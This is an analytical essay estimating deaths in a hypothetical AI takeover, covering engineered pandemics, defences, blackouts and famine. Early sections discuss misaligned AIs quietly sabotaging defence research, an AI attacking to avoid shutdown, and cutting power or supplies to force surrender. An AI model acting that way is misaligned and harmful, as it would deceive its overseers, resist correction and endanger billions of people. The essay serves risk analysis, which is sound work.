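Past pandemics don't set an upper limit on deaths from an engineered one, because natural pathogens evolve to spread, and killing as many people as possible rarely helps them spread. In 2022, the biologist Kevin Esvelt warned of "wildfire" pandemics, which would spread and kill so quickly that the workers who provide food, water and power would stop going to work. He wanted governments to stock reliable protective equipment for all of these workers. In 2025, several AI companies added safeguards to their new models because they couldn't rule out through testing that the models would help novices make biological weapons.

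Mirror life, which nobody has made, could be worse. Many molecules in living things are left- or right-handed, like gloves, and a mirror organism would use the opposite versions. In December 2024, 38 scientists warned in the journal *Science* that mirror bacteria might evade many of the defences that protect people, animals and plants from infection. They couldn't rule out lethal infections in a substantial share of plant and animal species, including humans. They argued that nobody should create such organisms without strong evidence that they would be safe.

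The scientists thought it would take at least a decade to make mirror bacteria, though very capable AI might shorten that. They warned of a possible outcome but didn't estimate its probability or death toll. Mirror bacteria would also be a poor tool for forcing a surrender. An AI might not be able to stop the infections once they had spread through the wild, so it couldn't credibly promise to spare those who gave in.

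### Could defences stop an attack?

Buterin's doubts about the biological attack in *AI 2027* start from an inconsistency he sees. The story has cures for most diseases by 2029, he writes in *My response to AI 2027*, yet human defences against biological attack seem to stay roughly where they are today.

Buterin guesses that filters, ventilation and germicidal lamps could cut the spread of airborne disease by a factor of four. Tests that tell people at once when they are infected could cut it by three, and better immune defences by 1.5. Together, that makes

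4 × 3 × 1.5 = 18,

and he gives a range of 10 to 20. Where nobody is immune, a person with measles infects about 12 to 18 others. An 18-fold cut would bring that down to one or fewer, so the disease would stop spreading, but a tenfold cut wouldn't be quite enough.

The estimate also assumes that the measures cover nearly everyone. If each measure reached only half of the situations in which people infect each other, the three factors would shrink to 1.6, 1.5 and 1.2, and together they would cut transmission about 2.9-fold. That would still stop a disease in which each patient infects 2.5 others, roughly like the original strain of COVID-19, but a person with measles would infect four to six others.

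Buterin accepts that a biological war with an AI would be "extremely dangerous" even with these defences. His argument also leaves out mirror life and tiny killer drones, though he doubts that either could produce such a sudden victory. He mainly hopes that the defences would deter an attack, because an AI that already holds a powerful position might not risk one that could partly fail. An AI about to be shut down has much less to lose, so it would be harder to deter. It might also attack years before anyone had built the more advanced defences.

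#### Who would build the defences?

Buterin's three conditions are that local authorities control their own security, that the leading AI cannot hack all of their defences, and that it has not persuaded people that they don't need any. Kokotajlo (2025), in *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, agrees that a friendly superintelligence could block any particular attack. But he expects power to be too concentrated by then for a strong enough rival to exist. In a comment on the same post, the AI safety researcher Abram Demski pointed out that all the best AIs in the scenario are allied with each other and would be developing the defences themselves. They could fail to produce a defence that stood in the way of a takeover, or produce a bad version of it.

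The researcher Tom Davidson replied that sabotage might expose the AIs. A company could ask its human experts for the 50 most promising defences and compare their list with the AI's. If the AI had missed a very good idea, the company would have grounds for suspicion. Kokotajlo thought the AI could fund many impressive projects while neglecting the few that would stop it, and that people wouldn't agree on whether this was sinister. He conceded that things would be different if the whole company distrusted its AI and pushed for better defences.

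They also disagreed about how large a lead the misaligned AIs would need. Kokotajlo feared that a friendly AI six months behind would lose. Davidson thought six months wouldn't matter much, because rolling out physical infrastructure and taking over would take years.

Some defences are easier to sabotage than others. Buterin imagines a wearable device that prints treatments and injects them automatically. A misaligned AI that controlled millions of these could kill the wearers without an epidemic. An air filter is much safer because it works without software and people can check with simple instruments whether it removes particles. Much of Demski's objection therefore wouldn't apply to filters and masks that people install or store before a takeover.

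Kokotajlo also admits that the real event would probably be less tidy than his scenario, and perhaps more like "a messy war". Partial defences could lead to such a war by saving billions of people from a single attack and leaving governments strong enough to fight on. More of the deaths would then come during the struggle.

Defences also have to exist before the attack, and Yudkowsky doubts that people would build them in time. He noted in a comment on the post that there was no massive investment in them even after COVID-19.

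## What happens to death rates when power, water and medical care fail?

The pandemic example above assumed that power and water kept running. In a takeover, an AI might cut them off to disrupt an enemy, or too few people might be left to run them. People would die roughly in the order that their supplies ran out. For example, a patient whose medical device has six hours of battery left would probably die before one with three weeks of insulin.

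### The first hours

When the power fails, people who rely on a machine to breathe have the least time. A home ventilator may run for several hours on its battery. A standard oxygen concentrator, which extracts oxygen from the air, stops immediately, and the patient then depends on spare cylinders. In New York City, 7.6% of households include someone who uses electric medical equipment, according to the NYC Health Department's *How power outages affect health*. Many of these people could manage without it for a while, however.

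A blackout in August 2003 left New York without power for about a day. Anderson and Bell (2012) used the city's death records from 1987 to 2005 to work out how many people would normally have died, allowing for weather and season, and estimated about 90 excess deaths. Accidental deaths more than doubled, and deaths from disease, which are far more common, rose by a quarter.

Failed equipment explains some of these deaths. In *Effects of the August 2003 Blackout*, Prezant, Clair and colleagues found a jump in ambulance calls and hospital visits for breathing and heart problems, which they linked to breathing devices that stopped working. A blackout can also kill people who own no medical equipment. *Health Effects of Coastal Storms and Flooding in Urban Areas*, a research review, lists other possible causes, such as slower ambulances, closed pharmacies and frail people climbing stairs because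 the lifts were out.

The blackout of 28 April 2025 cut power to mainland Spain and Portugal for about ten hours, in mild weather. Officials confirmed eight deaths, half of them from fires or carbon monoxide. Konstantinoudis and Riou (2026), in *Excess mortality attributable to the 2025 Iberian Peninsula blackout*, used a statistical model trained on deaths from 2010 to 2024 to predict how many people would have died that week without a blackout. Over three days, 167 more people died in Spain than predicted (95% credible interval 28 to 300), many of them women aged 85 or over. Portugal had no clear excess. They call the Spanish figure a 2.4% rise, but Spain normally has about 3,500 deaths in three days, so 167 would be nearly 5%.

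Even this small effect is uncertain. *Exploring all-cause mortality surveillance during the Iberian Peninsula power outage* (García-García, León-Gómez and colleagues, 2025) used Spain's official monitoring system and got a similar estimate of 147 extra deaths, but with a range from 35 fewer deaths than expected to 330 more. It also found excesses of about that size in other years, when there was no blackout. Konstantinoudis and Riou found no clear excess over the full week, possibly because some very frail people died only a few days early. That doesn't seem to have happened in New York, where the risk of death stayed slightly raised for the rest of August.

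### Heat, cold and carbon monoxide

After a day or two, the weather matters more. In February 2021, a winter storm left millions of Texans without power, some for several days. The state counted 246 deaths, according to Insurance Journal (2022). Cold killed 161 people, most of them aged 60 or older. Another 25 died when an existing illness got worse, for example because they couldn't get dialysis or oxygen. Carbon monoxide poisoning, a common danger when people run generators or burn fuel indoors, killed 19.

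KUT (2021), an Austin radio station, reported that BuzzFeed News estimated 702 excess deaths in Texas in a single week, with a range of 426 to 978. Neighbouring states that were also hit hard by the storm but kept most of their power had no spike in deaths. This suggests that the Texans died mainly from losing heating and other services, rather than from the storm itself.

Nursing homes allow a closer comparison, because one storm can cut power to some homes and spare others. *Association of Power Outage With Mortality and Hospitalizations* (Skarha, Gordon and colleagues, 2021) compared 27,892 residents whose homes lost power after Hurricane Irma hit Florida in 2017 with 26,203 whose homes didn't. Losing power raised the odds of dying within a week by 25% (95% confidence interval 5% to 48%), and within 30 days by 12%. The length of most outages was unknown, so these figures mix brief interruptions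 with long ones.

At one nursing home near Miami, 12 residents died after the air conditioning failed, although a working hospital was next door. Florida then required nursing homes to keep generators and enough fuel to cool their buildings for at least 96 hours. Moving residents out isn't always safer, since in several earlier hurricanes those who evacuated died at higher rates than those who stayed.

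The effect in Texas was also small in absolute terms. *Winter Storm Uri, Mortality, and Health Care Use of Nursing Home Residents* found that 231 of 1,174 nursing homes lost power or water, and that the outages raised their residents' death rate by about 0.13 percentage points.

### Dialysis and insulin

Kidney patients on haemodialysis usually need three four-hour sessions a week, with steady power and very pure water. Dangerous potassium levels or fluid in the lungs can develop within days of a missed session, according to Think Global Health's *Cuba's Health Care Buckles Under Fuel Blockade*. Patients who stop dialysis typically die within a week or two.

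People with type 1 diabetes make almost no insulin, and without injections they can become fatally ill within days. A vial of insulin lasts about four weeks at room temperature, so losing refrigeration is less dangerous than losing the supply, and most deaths from lack of insulin would come after local stocks ran out.

Roughly 3 to 4 million people worldwide are on dialysis, and about 9 million have type 1 diabetes. If all of them died, the toll would be more than 12 million, or about 0.15% of humanity. That is about a twentieth of the share killed in the Second World War. Adding newborns in incubators, surgical patients and people who have heart attacks would raise the total. In the pandemic example, the allowance for untreated everyday emergencies was about 30 million deaths, or 0.4% of humanity. To kill several per cent of the population, a blackout would have to deprive healthy people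 of necessities such as clean water or food.

### Three months without power in Puerto Rico

Hurricane Maria struck Puerto Rico on 20 September 2017 and destroyed its electricity grid. By the end of the year, households had gone an average of 84 days without power and 68 without water. The official death toll remained at 64 for months.

For *Mortality in Puerto Rico after Hurricane Maria* (2018), Kishore, Marqués and colleagues surveyed 3,299 randomly chosen households early that year and asked who had died. They calculated an annual death rate of 14.3 per 1,000 people after the storm, 62% above the rate for the same months of 2016. Newspapers widely repeated the resulting estimate of 4,645 excess deaths, usually without its range of 793 to 8,498. The range is wide because the households reported only 38 deaths after the hurricane. Each represented more than 300 deaths on the island, so five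 fewer reported deaths would have lowered the estimate by over 1,500.

Death certificates give a firmer answer, but researchers still have to estimate how many people would have died without the hurricane. *Differential and persistent risk of excess mortality from Hurricane Maria* (Santos-Burgoa, Sandberg and colleagues, 2018) estimated 1,191 excess deaths if Puerto Rico's population had followed census projections, and 2,975 after allowing for the many people who had left. Both estimates use the same number of death certificates, but the second is higher because fewer deaths would be expected in a smaller population.

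| Method | Deaths due to Maria | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Initial official count | 64 | To early December 2017 |
| Household survey | 4,645 (793–8,498) | To December 2017 |
| Death certificates, ignoring people who left | 1,191 (836–1,544) | To February 2018 |
| Death certificates, allowing for people who left | 2,975 (2,658–3,290) | To February 2018 |
| Simple comparison with the year before | 1,650 | To March 2018 |

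The last row comes from *Excess mortality and associated community risk factors related to hurricane Maria* (Cowan, Zavala and colleagues, 2025), which didn't calculate how many people would have died in the smaller population. It cites a review of all the estimates that puts the toll at 3,000 to 3,500. The figure of 2,975, or 0.09% of the island's people, is probably about right.

#### Who died, and of what?

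*A Closer Look at Indirect Causes of Death After Hurricane Maria* (Lugo and Rivera, 2023) covers the period from the storm to the end of March. It estimates 587 excess deaths from heart disease, 252 from diabetes, 153 from sepsis (a dangerous reaction to infection) and 129 from kidney failure. The ranges around these estimates are wide, for example 28 to 501 for diabetes.

The diabetes deaths came early, with 93 in the first 11 days and 56 in all of October. Deaths from kidney disease continued for months. Dialysis centres had lost power, and their generators weren't built to run that long. Lugo and Rivera suggest that a lack of clean water contributed to the sepsis deaths, since 20 of the island's 51 wastewater plants were still out of service a month after the storm. They found no clear rise in deaths from cancer, which usually kills more slowly.

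Most people who depended on electricity survived. In the household survey, 9.5% of households reported problems with breathing equipment that needed power, which would be about 108,000 households across the island. If one person had died in a tenth of those households, the toll would have been more than 10,000, well above the top of the survey's range. Some of the survivors presumably borrowed generators, found oxygen cylinders, or moved in with relatives who had power.

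### Water, sewage and infection

After a blackout starts, water can keep flowing until the storage tanks are empty. Then toilets stop flushing, sewage plants release untreated waste, and people may have to drink from rivers. The illnesses that follow are often easy to treat. Without treatment, cholera can kill up to half of people with severe cases, but fewer than 1% of patients die if they get clean water, salts and sugar in time.

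In July 1994, between 500,000 and 800,000 Rwandan refugees crossed into what was then Zaire and settled around the town of Goma, on volcanic rock with almost no clean water or latrines. Nearly 50,000 of them, or 6 to 10%, died within a month, mainly of cholera and dysentery. That is a far higher toll than in any of the blackouts above. The death rate fell sharply the next month as relief agencies brought in water and treatment. Goma shows how quickly infection can kill people without clean water, though a city that lost its water supply would usually be less crowded than the camps, and its people would start out healthier.

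#### The dispute over Iraq

The bombing of Iraq in early 1991 cut the country's electricity output to about 4% of its pre-war level. Water pumps and sewage plants stopped, and untreated sewage flowed into the rivers that people drank from. Power was back to perhaps a quarter of its old level by May, but trade sanctions limited imports of spare parts and medicine.

That August and September, a team led by the epidemiologist Alberto Ascherio surveyed families across Iraq about 16,076 children. They found that the death rate among children under five had more than tripled since the start of the war, and estimated that 46,900 more children than expected had died by the end of August. In 1993, the demographer Beth Osborne Daponte attributed 111,000 deaths in 1991, among people of all ages, to the war's effects on health, compared with about 3,500 civilians killed directly.

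It is much less clear how many of these people died because the power was off. In the survey, the child death rate rose 5.3-fold in northern Iraq but only 1.7-fold in Baghdad. If the loss of electricity and piped water had been the main cause, one would expect Baghdad, a large modern city, to be among the worst affected. In the north, hundreds of thousands of Kurds had fled into the mountains after the government crushed their uprising, and many children there died of cold and diarrhoea.

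Researchers have also disputed how high child mortality in Iraq was during the rest of the 1990s. A 1999 UNICEF survey suggested that half a million more children had died since 1991 than would have died if earlier trends had continued. Surveys after the fall of Saddam Hussein's government found no large, lasting rise in child mortality, and the demographers Tim Dyson and Valeria Cetorelli concluded in 2017 that the government had manipulated the 1999 data.

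That doesn't rule out a short surge in 1991. If child mortality rose 3.2-fold for eight months and was normal for the rest of a five-year period, the average for the period would rise by only

(8 × 3.2 + 52) ÷ 60 − 1 ≈ 29%.

A large survey might detect that, but it would be easier to miss than a tripling. Iraq is reasonable evidence that losing power and water in wartime can kill tens of thousands of people in a country of 18 million, but it is poor evidence for any exact number.

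### Cuba, Gaza and Ukraine

Cuba's power supply has been failing for several years, and much faster since the United States restricted its fuel imports in early 2026. By mid-May, daily blackouts often lasted more than 20 hours. In September, the national grid collapsed for at least the sixth time that year, according to CBS News' *Cuba's power grid collapses again*. About 84% of the country's water-pumping systems need electricity, and 2,888 dialysis patients face an unreliable supply.

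Cuba's infant mortality rate was 9.9 deaths per 1,000 births in 2025, before the fuel restrictions began, according to PAHO (2026), the health agency for the Americas. The rate was 7.1 in 2024. With around 70,000 births a year, the increase means roughly 200 more infant deaths. UN Geneva's *Children are dying as US sanctions push Cuba to the brink* (2026) also gives the rate as 9.9, but reports that it has doubled.

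Cuba had many other problems at the time. More than 12,000 doctors left in 2021 and 2022, according to CiberCuba's *A study attributes the increase in infant mortality in Cuba* (2026), and medicines were already scarce. The same article gives an infant mortality rate of 14 per 1,000 for Havana in January 2026, but one month in one city involves few deaths, so the rate can jump by chance. Rodríguez (2026), in *Cuba quantifies impact of US oil blockade on children's health*, relays a state media report that survival among children with cancer has fallen from 85% to 65% since January. Doctors usually measure cancer survival over several years, so a drop over five months is hard to interpret.

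Cuba hadn't released maternal or infant mortality figures for 2026 when Think Global Health reviewed the crisis in the spring, and the Pan American Health Organization lists no overall death rate even for 2025. Without those figures, nobody can say how many people the blackouts have killed.

Gaza lost its normal electricity supply in October 2023. The 8,540 excess non-violent deaths in the household survey described earlier come to about 0.4% of the population over 15 months. Hunger, displacement and destroyed hospitals contributed to these deaths, along with the lack of power. Gaza's population is very young, and an older one would have had more people with heart disease or failing kidneys.

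Ukraine has had long blackouts since Russia began bombing its power system in October 2022, but their effect on the death rate is hard to isolate. Millions of people have left, the last census was in 2001, and the government can't record deaths normally in occupied areas. As in Puerto Rico, an estimate of excess deaths would depend heavily on how many people had stayed.

### Why these figures don't scale up

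The cases differ enormously in their death rates, even allowing for population:

| Case | Time without normal power | Excess deaths | Per 100,000 people | Same rate among 8.2 billion people |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spain, 2025 | About 10 hours | 167 | 0.3 | 28,000 |
| New York City, 2003 | About a day | 90 | 1.1 | 90,000 |
| Texas, 2021 | Up to several days | 702 | 2.4 | 200,000 |
| Puerto Rico, 2017–18 | At least 84 days on average | 2,975 | 90 | 7.4 million |
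| Gaza, 2023–25, non-violent deaths only | 15 months | 8,540 | 390 | 32 million |
| Iraq, 1991 (disputed) | Months, with partial recovery | 111,000 | 620 | 50 million |

Duration explains a lot of the difference between the two tolls. If New York's rate of 1.1 deaths per 100,000 people a day had continued for 84 days, the toll would have been about 92 per 100,000, almost the same as Puerto Rico's. The match is partly luck, because the causes of death were different and the hurricane did other damage. Still, a year at New York's rate is a natural starting point for estimating deaths from a worldwide failure. About 0.4% of people would die, or 33 million.

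This is probably much too low for a failure that lasted months. In every case in the table, the rest of the world still had power. The rest of the United States sent Puerto Rico food, water, fuel, generators and repair crews, and 41% of the people who left their homes because of the hurricane went to the mainland, where hospitals were working. Ukraine has imported electricity and replacement equipment from the rest of Europe. Even in Gaza, some food and medicine came in by lorry. If the power failed everywhere, dialysis patients could not be sent to working hospitals elsewhere, and insulin deliveries would stop.

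Backup power also depends on fuel deliveries. A hospital with four days of diesel can get through a four-day blackout with few extra deaths. On the fifth day it needs more fuel, which takes a working depot and a driver who still comes to work. The death toll could therefore jump when stocks run out, even if shorter blackouts had caused few deaths. Water treatment chemicals, antibiotics and spare parts would run out at different times, and each shortage would make the others harder to fix.

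The extrapolation could be too high for three reasons. The deaths in Puerto Rico, Gaza and Iraq include some that storms or fighting would have caused even if the power had stayed on. The most dependent patients die early, so their death rate can't continue for a year. Roughly 700 million people already live without electricity at home and would lose less at first, though many of them still need vaccines, medicines and fuel from places that have power. These corrections matter most for a short failure and seem small next to the loss of outside help in a long one.

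In a takeover, the AI might be the only source of help. If it cut the power for ten hours, won, and then restored it, the death toll might be similar to that of Spain's blackout. If the fighting went on for months, repair crews would be working in a war zone, and people might get fuel and medicine only if they surrendered. A victorious AI could probably restore the water supply with little effort, but it would have to do so within days or weeks to save most of the people at risk, and it might still be securing its victory then.

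None of these cases shows what would happen if food production and deliveries stopped worldwide. The claim that 90% of Americans would die in a year without electricity depends mostly on starvation, which could kill far more people than the loss of medical care.

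## How many could starve if industry and trade stopped?

Most people eat food that somebody else grew, and nearly every step in producing and delivering it uses electricity or fuel. Pumps water the crops, factories make fertiliser and pesticides, and diesel drives the tractors, lorries and ships. Mills, cold stores and the pumps at filling stations run on electricity.

In the worst case, which researchers call global catastrophic infrastructure loss, electricity and the industry that depends on it fail across much of the world for months or longer. The causes they usually consider are nuclear weapons exploding high above the ground, solar storms, cyberattacks on many power grids at once, and a pandemic so deadly that workers stay at home. García Martínez, Behr and colleagues (2025), in *Resilient foods for preventing global famine*, add rapid progress in AI as a possible risk factor. An AI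 that still needed the grid would try to avoid such a collapse, but it might cause one anyway by starting a war or an epidemic.

### How long would stocks last?

The food closest to people would run out first. William Graham, who chaired a US congressional commission on electromagnetic attacks, agreed at a 2008 hearing that an average city has about three days' food (House Committee on Armed Services, *Threat Posed by Electromagnetic Pulse (EMP) Attack*, 2009). Regional warehouses in the United States typically hold another 30 days of perishable food. *An assessment of threats to the American power grid* (2019) points out that most of it would spoil without refrigeration.

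The world has much more food than that, mainly as grain. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) estimates global reserves at four to seven months. But people in Chicago can't eat grain stored in Kansas unless somebody can bring it to them.

Farms would also depend on stored fuel. Moersdorf and colleagues estimate that the world has about 147 million tonnes of diesel in storage (in oil equivalent) and that farms use 111 million tonnes of oil products a year. Tractors could therefore run for another year, and the researchers set aside the stored petrol for essential transport. But most heavy lorries and many trains and ships also run on diesel, and they would have to share the remaining 36 million tonnes with the backup generators at hospitals and waterworks.

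Fertiliser would run out sooner. The yearly surplus of nitrogen fertiliser is about 12% of what farmers use, so the first crop after the disaster would get roughly a tenth of the normal amount. Moersdorf and colleagues found no figures for pesticide stocks, so they assumed a similar share.

Hunger could therefore come in two waves. If deliveries stopped, people in cities would begin to starve within weeks. If deliveries continued, the danger would come a year or more later, after people had eaten the reserves and farmers had brought in smaller harvests.

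### Where does the 90% figure come from?

The claim that a long blackout would kill 90% of Americans seems to come from a novel. At the 2008 hearing, Congressman Roscoe Bartlett described an advance copy of *One Second After*, in which a nuclear weapon explodes about 300 miles above Nebraska. This causes an electromagnetic pulse, a burst of energy that damages electronics and power grids over a huge area. A year later, 90% of the population is dead and New York City has 25,000 people left. Bartlett asked whether this was realistic, and Graham answered, "We think that is in the correct range."

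Graham reasoned that most of the 300 million people in the United States didn't produce their own food, and that a basically rural economy could probably support about 30 million.

Later witnesses repeated the number without the reasoning. Pry (2014), a former member of the commission's staff, testified in *Electromagnetic Pulse* that such an event could kill 9 in 10 Americans through starvation, disease and the collapse of society. In *The EMP Threat*, Pry (2015) changed this to "up to" 9 in 10. Two months later, the former CIA director James Woolsey (2015) wrote that Graham's commission had warned that up to 90% of Americans could die. In spoken answers published in Power Magazine's *Expert*, he said that the commission's 2008 report dealt briefly with two estimates of the deaths, one of two-thirds of the population and one of 90%. With about 320 million Americans at the time, those estimates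 differed by about 75 million deaths.

*An assessment of threats to the American power grid* couldn't confirm the source of the claim and found no published model behind it. The passage it quotes from the commission's 2008 report says that "many people will die" but gives no number. The assessment adds that Graham offered no estimate of deaths in his 2004 testimony, but it doesn't mention his exchange with Bartlett four years later.

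Graham's 30 million looks low as a limit on what the land could support. The United States had about 76 million people in 1900, when few farmers had tractors or synthetic fertiliser and the cultivated area was only slightly smaller than it is now. But nearly 40% of Americans lived on farms then, compared with less than 2% today, and the country had railways and millions of working horses and mules. Lowell Wood, another member of the commission, told Congress in 2004 that the country no longer has those animals, so without fuel "we would miss the harvest, and we would starve the following winter".

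The country also grows far more than its people eat. García Martínez and colleagues calculate that the corn Americans turned into biofuel in 2022 contained enough calories for about 600 million people, nearly twice the country's population.

The 90% figure is best read as a guess about the worst case. A person can live for one to two months without food, so most people in cities would starve within a year if no food reached them. But the death toll depends mainly on whether food would reach them, and neither Graham nor the later witnesses showed that none would.

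### Would food still reach people?

Blouin, Herwix and colleagues (2024), in *Assessing the Impact of Catastrophic Electricity Loss on the Food Supply Chain*, made a first attempt to model this. Their model tracks how a shortage spreads over time between five things that food deliveries depend on: the electric grid, liquid fuels, the internet, transport and the workforce. For example, a refinery without power might stop making diesel, so lorries stop running and shops run out of food despite plenty in the warehouse.

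Blouin and colleagues tested the model on Venezuela's 2019 blackouts and consider the result evidence that it can make valid predictions. Caracas Chronicles' *Amid the Blackouts, Remaining Businesses Barely Survive* (2019) reports that people in the city of El Vigía had electricity for only a couple of hours a day, at a voltage too low to start a fridge. One supermarket's generator broke down twice in three weeks. In the farming states, the outages reduced the supply of pumped water, and farmers had sown only a third as much rice as the year before.

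Venezuela's blackouts are a reasonable test of how shops and deliveries cope with repeated outages, but a weaker test of a year without power, because the country had some electricity between blackouts and could still import food. Its farm output had also collapsed before 2019, so it is hard to tell how much of the damage the blackouts caused.

The researchers then applied the model to the United States. In the model, if a cyberattack severely damaged the grid and recovery took weeks or months, people would eat much less, but there would probably still be enough calories for everyone if food were shared fairly. An electromagnetic pulse that hit most of the mainland and caused damage that took a year to repair could cause a famine.

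"Famine" covers a wide range of death tolls. The threshold that international monitors use includes at least two deaths a day for every 10,000 people. If that rate lasted a year, it would kill

2 × 365 ÷ 10,000 = 7.3%

of the population, or about 25 million Americans. A famine can be much worse than the threshold, but the word alone doesn't support a figure of 90%.

How an AI cut the power would therefore matter a lot. If it only switched off the grid's control systems, it could turn them back on after winning. If it destroyed the large transformers that move electricity over long distances, it would need replacements, and manufacturers take 12 to 24 months to deliver one even when demand is low.

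### What could farms grow without industry?

Moersdorf and colleagues studied the slower problem of shrinking harvests. They divided the world's farmland into squares about nine kilometres wide and looked at four crops that provide 57% of the calories people eat. They estimated how much fertiliser, pesticide, irrigation and machinery each add to yields by comparing farmers who use a lot of them with farmers who use very little, allowing for differences in climate and soil. They then predicted what every square would yield without these inputs.

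In the first year, farmers in the model still have fuel and about a tenth of their usual fertiliser and pesticides, but no powered irrigation. After that they have only manure, working animals and whatever water flows without a pump.

| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss in later years |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Soybeans | 15% | 42% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |

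Soybeans do well at first because they take nitrogen from the air and need little fertiliser. They depend heavily on machinery, though, so their yields drop once the fuel is gone. (García Martínez and colleagues give 37% as the loss for wheat without any industrial inputs, but this is the first-year figure.)

Yields fall most where farms are most productive. Average yields in North America and Oceania fall by about 30% in the first year and 48% after that, and those in Europe and South America by about 25% and then 44%. Parts of central Europe lose up to 75%. In Africa, where many farmers use few of these inputs, the loss is about 26% over both periods.

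The real losses may well be larger. The model has no data on seeds. Most corn farmers buy new hybrid seed, and seed saved from their own crops might grow poorly. The model also assumes that farmers could return to methods most of them have never used. Ploughing with one animal per five hectares, as the researchers assume, would take around 300 million cattle worldwide. There are more than 1.4 billion, but few have ever pulled a plough, and breeders haven't raised them for it. An earlier estimate, based on yields before industrial farming, was a 60% loss.

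A more basic weakness of the method is that farms using little fertiliser differ from other farms in many ways, and a statistical model can wrongly attribute the effects of those differences to fertiliser. The model predicts, for instance, that rice yields would rise by over 10% without pesticides. Moersdorf and colleagues call this result surprising and suspect problems with the data. The general pattern of industrial farming regions suffering most is more believable than any single percentage.

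### Would countries keep exporting?

About two-thirds of countries import more food than they export, according to *Resilience to abrupt global catastrophic risks disrupting trade*. For them, other countries' harvests can matter as much as their own.

*Food trade disruption after global catastrophes* (Jehn, Gajewski and colleagues, 2025) combined the predicted harvests with 2022 records of food trade between countries. In its model, a country that loses 30% of its yield cuts all of its exports by 30%. With the losses that Moersdorf and colleagues predict for later years, most countries would lose 20 to 30% of their wheat imports, and some in Africa and Europe would lose 40 to 60%. Rice imports would fall by a similar amount, and soybean imports by roughly 20 to 40%. A nuclear winter with similar average crop losses would disrupt trade much more, because it would destroy nearly all of the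 harvest in some major exporting countries.

The rule about exports is convenient for a first estimate, but it probably overstates how much food importers would get. Suppose a country grows 100 tonnes of wheat, eats 70 and exports 30. If its harvest falls to 70 tonnes, in the model it exports 21 and keeps 49. Its government could instead ban exports, so that people at home ate as before and importers got nothing. Moersdorf and colleagues warn that one such ban could lead to others, as countries fear they won't be able to buy food abroad.

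The model also leaves out any breakdown in shipping. Argentina grows enough crops to meet the calorie needs of about 600 million people, 13 times its population. After a 44% loss, it would still grow enough for over 330 million. Without fuel for ships, nearly all of the surplus would stay in Argentina while people in importing countries starved.

### From lost food to deaths

A 40% fall in the harvest doesn't mean that 40% of people die, because people directly eat only about 55 of every 100 calories in the world's crops. Animals eat 36, and biofuels and other uses take 9. The animals return only about 4 calories as meat, milk and eggs, so people end up with 59. If farmers lost 40% of their crops and people ate everything that was left, they would have 60.

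That calculation can be turned into a rough death toll. Suppose that shops and kitchens now receive about 3,000 calories a day for each person in the world and that people waste a fifth of this. Each person needs 2,100 calories, the figure that García Martínez and colleagues use. If crops fall by 40% and nothing else changes, the amount that people eat is

3,000 × 0.6 × 0.8 = 1,440 calories a day.

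That is enough for 1,440 ÷ 2,100 ≈ 69% of people. If those people get a full ration and the others get nothing, about 2.6 billion of the world's 8.2 billion people starve.

Changing one or two of the assumptions gives very different results:

| Harvest | What happens to the food | People left without food |
|---|---|---|
| 40% lower | Feed, biofuel and waste take their usual shares | 2.6 billion |
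| 40% lower | People waste half as much | 1.9 billion |
| 40% lower | Half of the feed and biofuel crops go to people | 610 million |
| 40% lower | All of the feed and biofuel crops go to people | None |
| 40% lower | All crops go to people, but half of the food never reaches them | 3.4 billion |
| 40% lower | All crops go to people, but three-quarters never reaches them | 5.8 billion |
| Normal | Usual shares, but half of the food never reaches people | 3.5 billion |

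The same harvest could feed everyone or leave 70% of humanity without food. Failed deliveries can also cause a disaster even if farms produce as much as they do today, as the last row shows.

Food reserves would delay starvation. In the first row, the world falls 31% short of its food needs each year. Reserves that could feed everyone for six months would cover that gap for about 19 months, if people could get to them. That might be long enough to repair power grids and restart fertiliser factories. But if the shortage came from a lack of transport, most of the reserves would be as hard to reach as the new harvest.

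The example also assumes that some people get food and others get none. If everyone in the first row shared equally, each person would get 1,440 calories a day. In an American experiment in 1944 and 1945, 36 healthy young men lived on slightly more than that for 24 weeks. They lost about a quarter of their weight, but all survived. Old people, small children and the sick would do worse, and nobody could live that way indefinitely. Equal sharing might keep most people alive through a short crisis, but in a long one it could kill more people than giving full rations to some.

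A larger loss would leave less room for these adjustments. If yields fell by 60%, about 1.8 billion people would go without food even if nobody fed crops to animals or turned them into fuel.

### Could everyone be fed without industry?

Cole, Denkenberger and colleagues argue in *Feeding Everyone if Industry is Disabled* (2016) that everyone could still be fed. They propose wasting less food, giving feed and biofuel crops to people, growing many more legumes, which add nitrogen to the soil, and burning wood in landfills for energy, phosphorus and potassium. They calculate that these measures would produce enough food for everyone. If people also planted more land, fished from sailing ships and extracted calories from crop residues, they could produce several times as much food as humanity needs.

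These proposals are part of wider research on resilient foods, which ALLFED promotes. García Martínez and colleagues say that a resilient food must be able to feed a significant share of the population, and that producers must be able to increase output before stored food runs out. Many candidates wouldn't help in a worldwide blackout. For example, factories that grow edible microbes on natural gas need power and spare parts. Without industry, most of the extra food would have to come from changes to ordinary farming.

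People would have to adapt quickly. Animals now eat enough crops each month to feed humanity for about three weeks, so any delay in reducing their numbers would use up food that people could eat. Farmers couldn't slaughter all their animals at once, because abattoirs and cold stores have limited capacity. García Martínez and colleagues think it would be easier to stop breeding animals and let their numbers fall. Millions of people might also have to move to the countryside and learn to farm by hand before the next planting season. Storing several years' food in advance would avoid much of this, but Denkenberger and colleagues consider it too expensive.

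David Denkenberger, who co-founded ALLFED, is an author of all five main studies here: the delivery model, the harvest model, the trade model, the 2016 calculation and the review of resilient foods. The trade model also takes its harvests from Moersdorf and colleagues, so agreement among the five studies shouldn't count as five independent pieces of evidence. But the group shows little sign of exaggerating the danger to support its work, since its calculations of what people could grow are among the most hopeful in the field.

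#### The part that governments play

Cole and colleagues show that there could be enough food, but not that people would get it. Somebody has to ration the grain, choose which lorries get diesel, and persuade farmers to give up their animals. Baum et al. (2015) point out that people need working distribution systems as well as food, and that if transport stops, each area has to feed itself. *No Place to Hide* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026), a review of research on which places would cope best with global catastrophes, describes everything else as "downstream" of effective government.

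Cuba and North Korea suggest how much this can matter. Both lost the cheap fuel and fertiliser that their farms depended on when the Soviet Union collapsed. In Cuba, the average person's food intake fell by about a third in the early 1990s, but the state rationed food and few people starved. North Korea had a famine that killed between 240,000 and more than a million of its 21 million people. The comparison is imperfect because North Korea has colder winters and also suffered severe floods. Both countries could also get some food from abroad, where farms and ships were still working.

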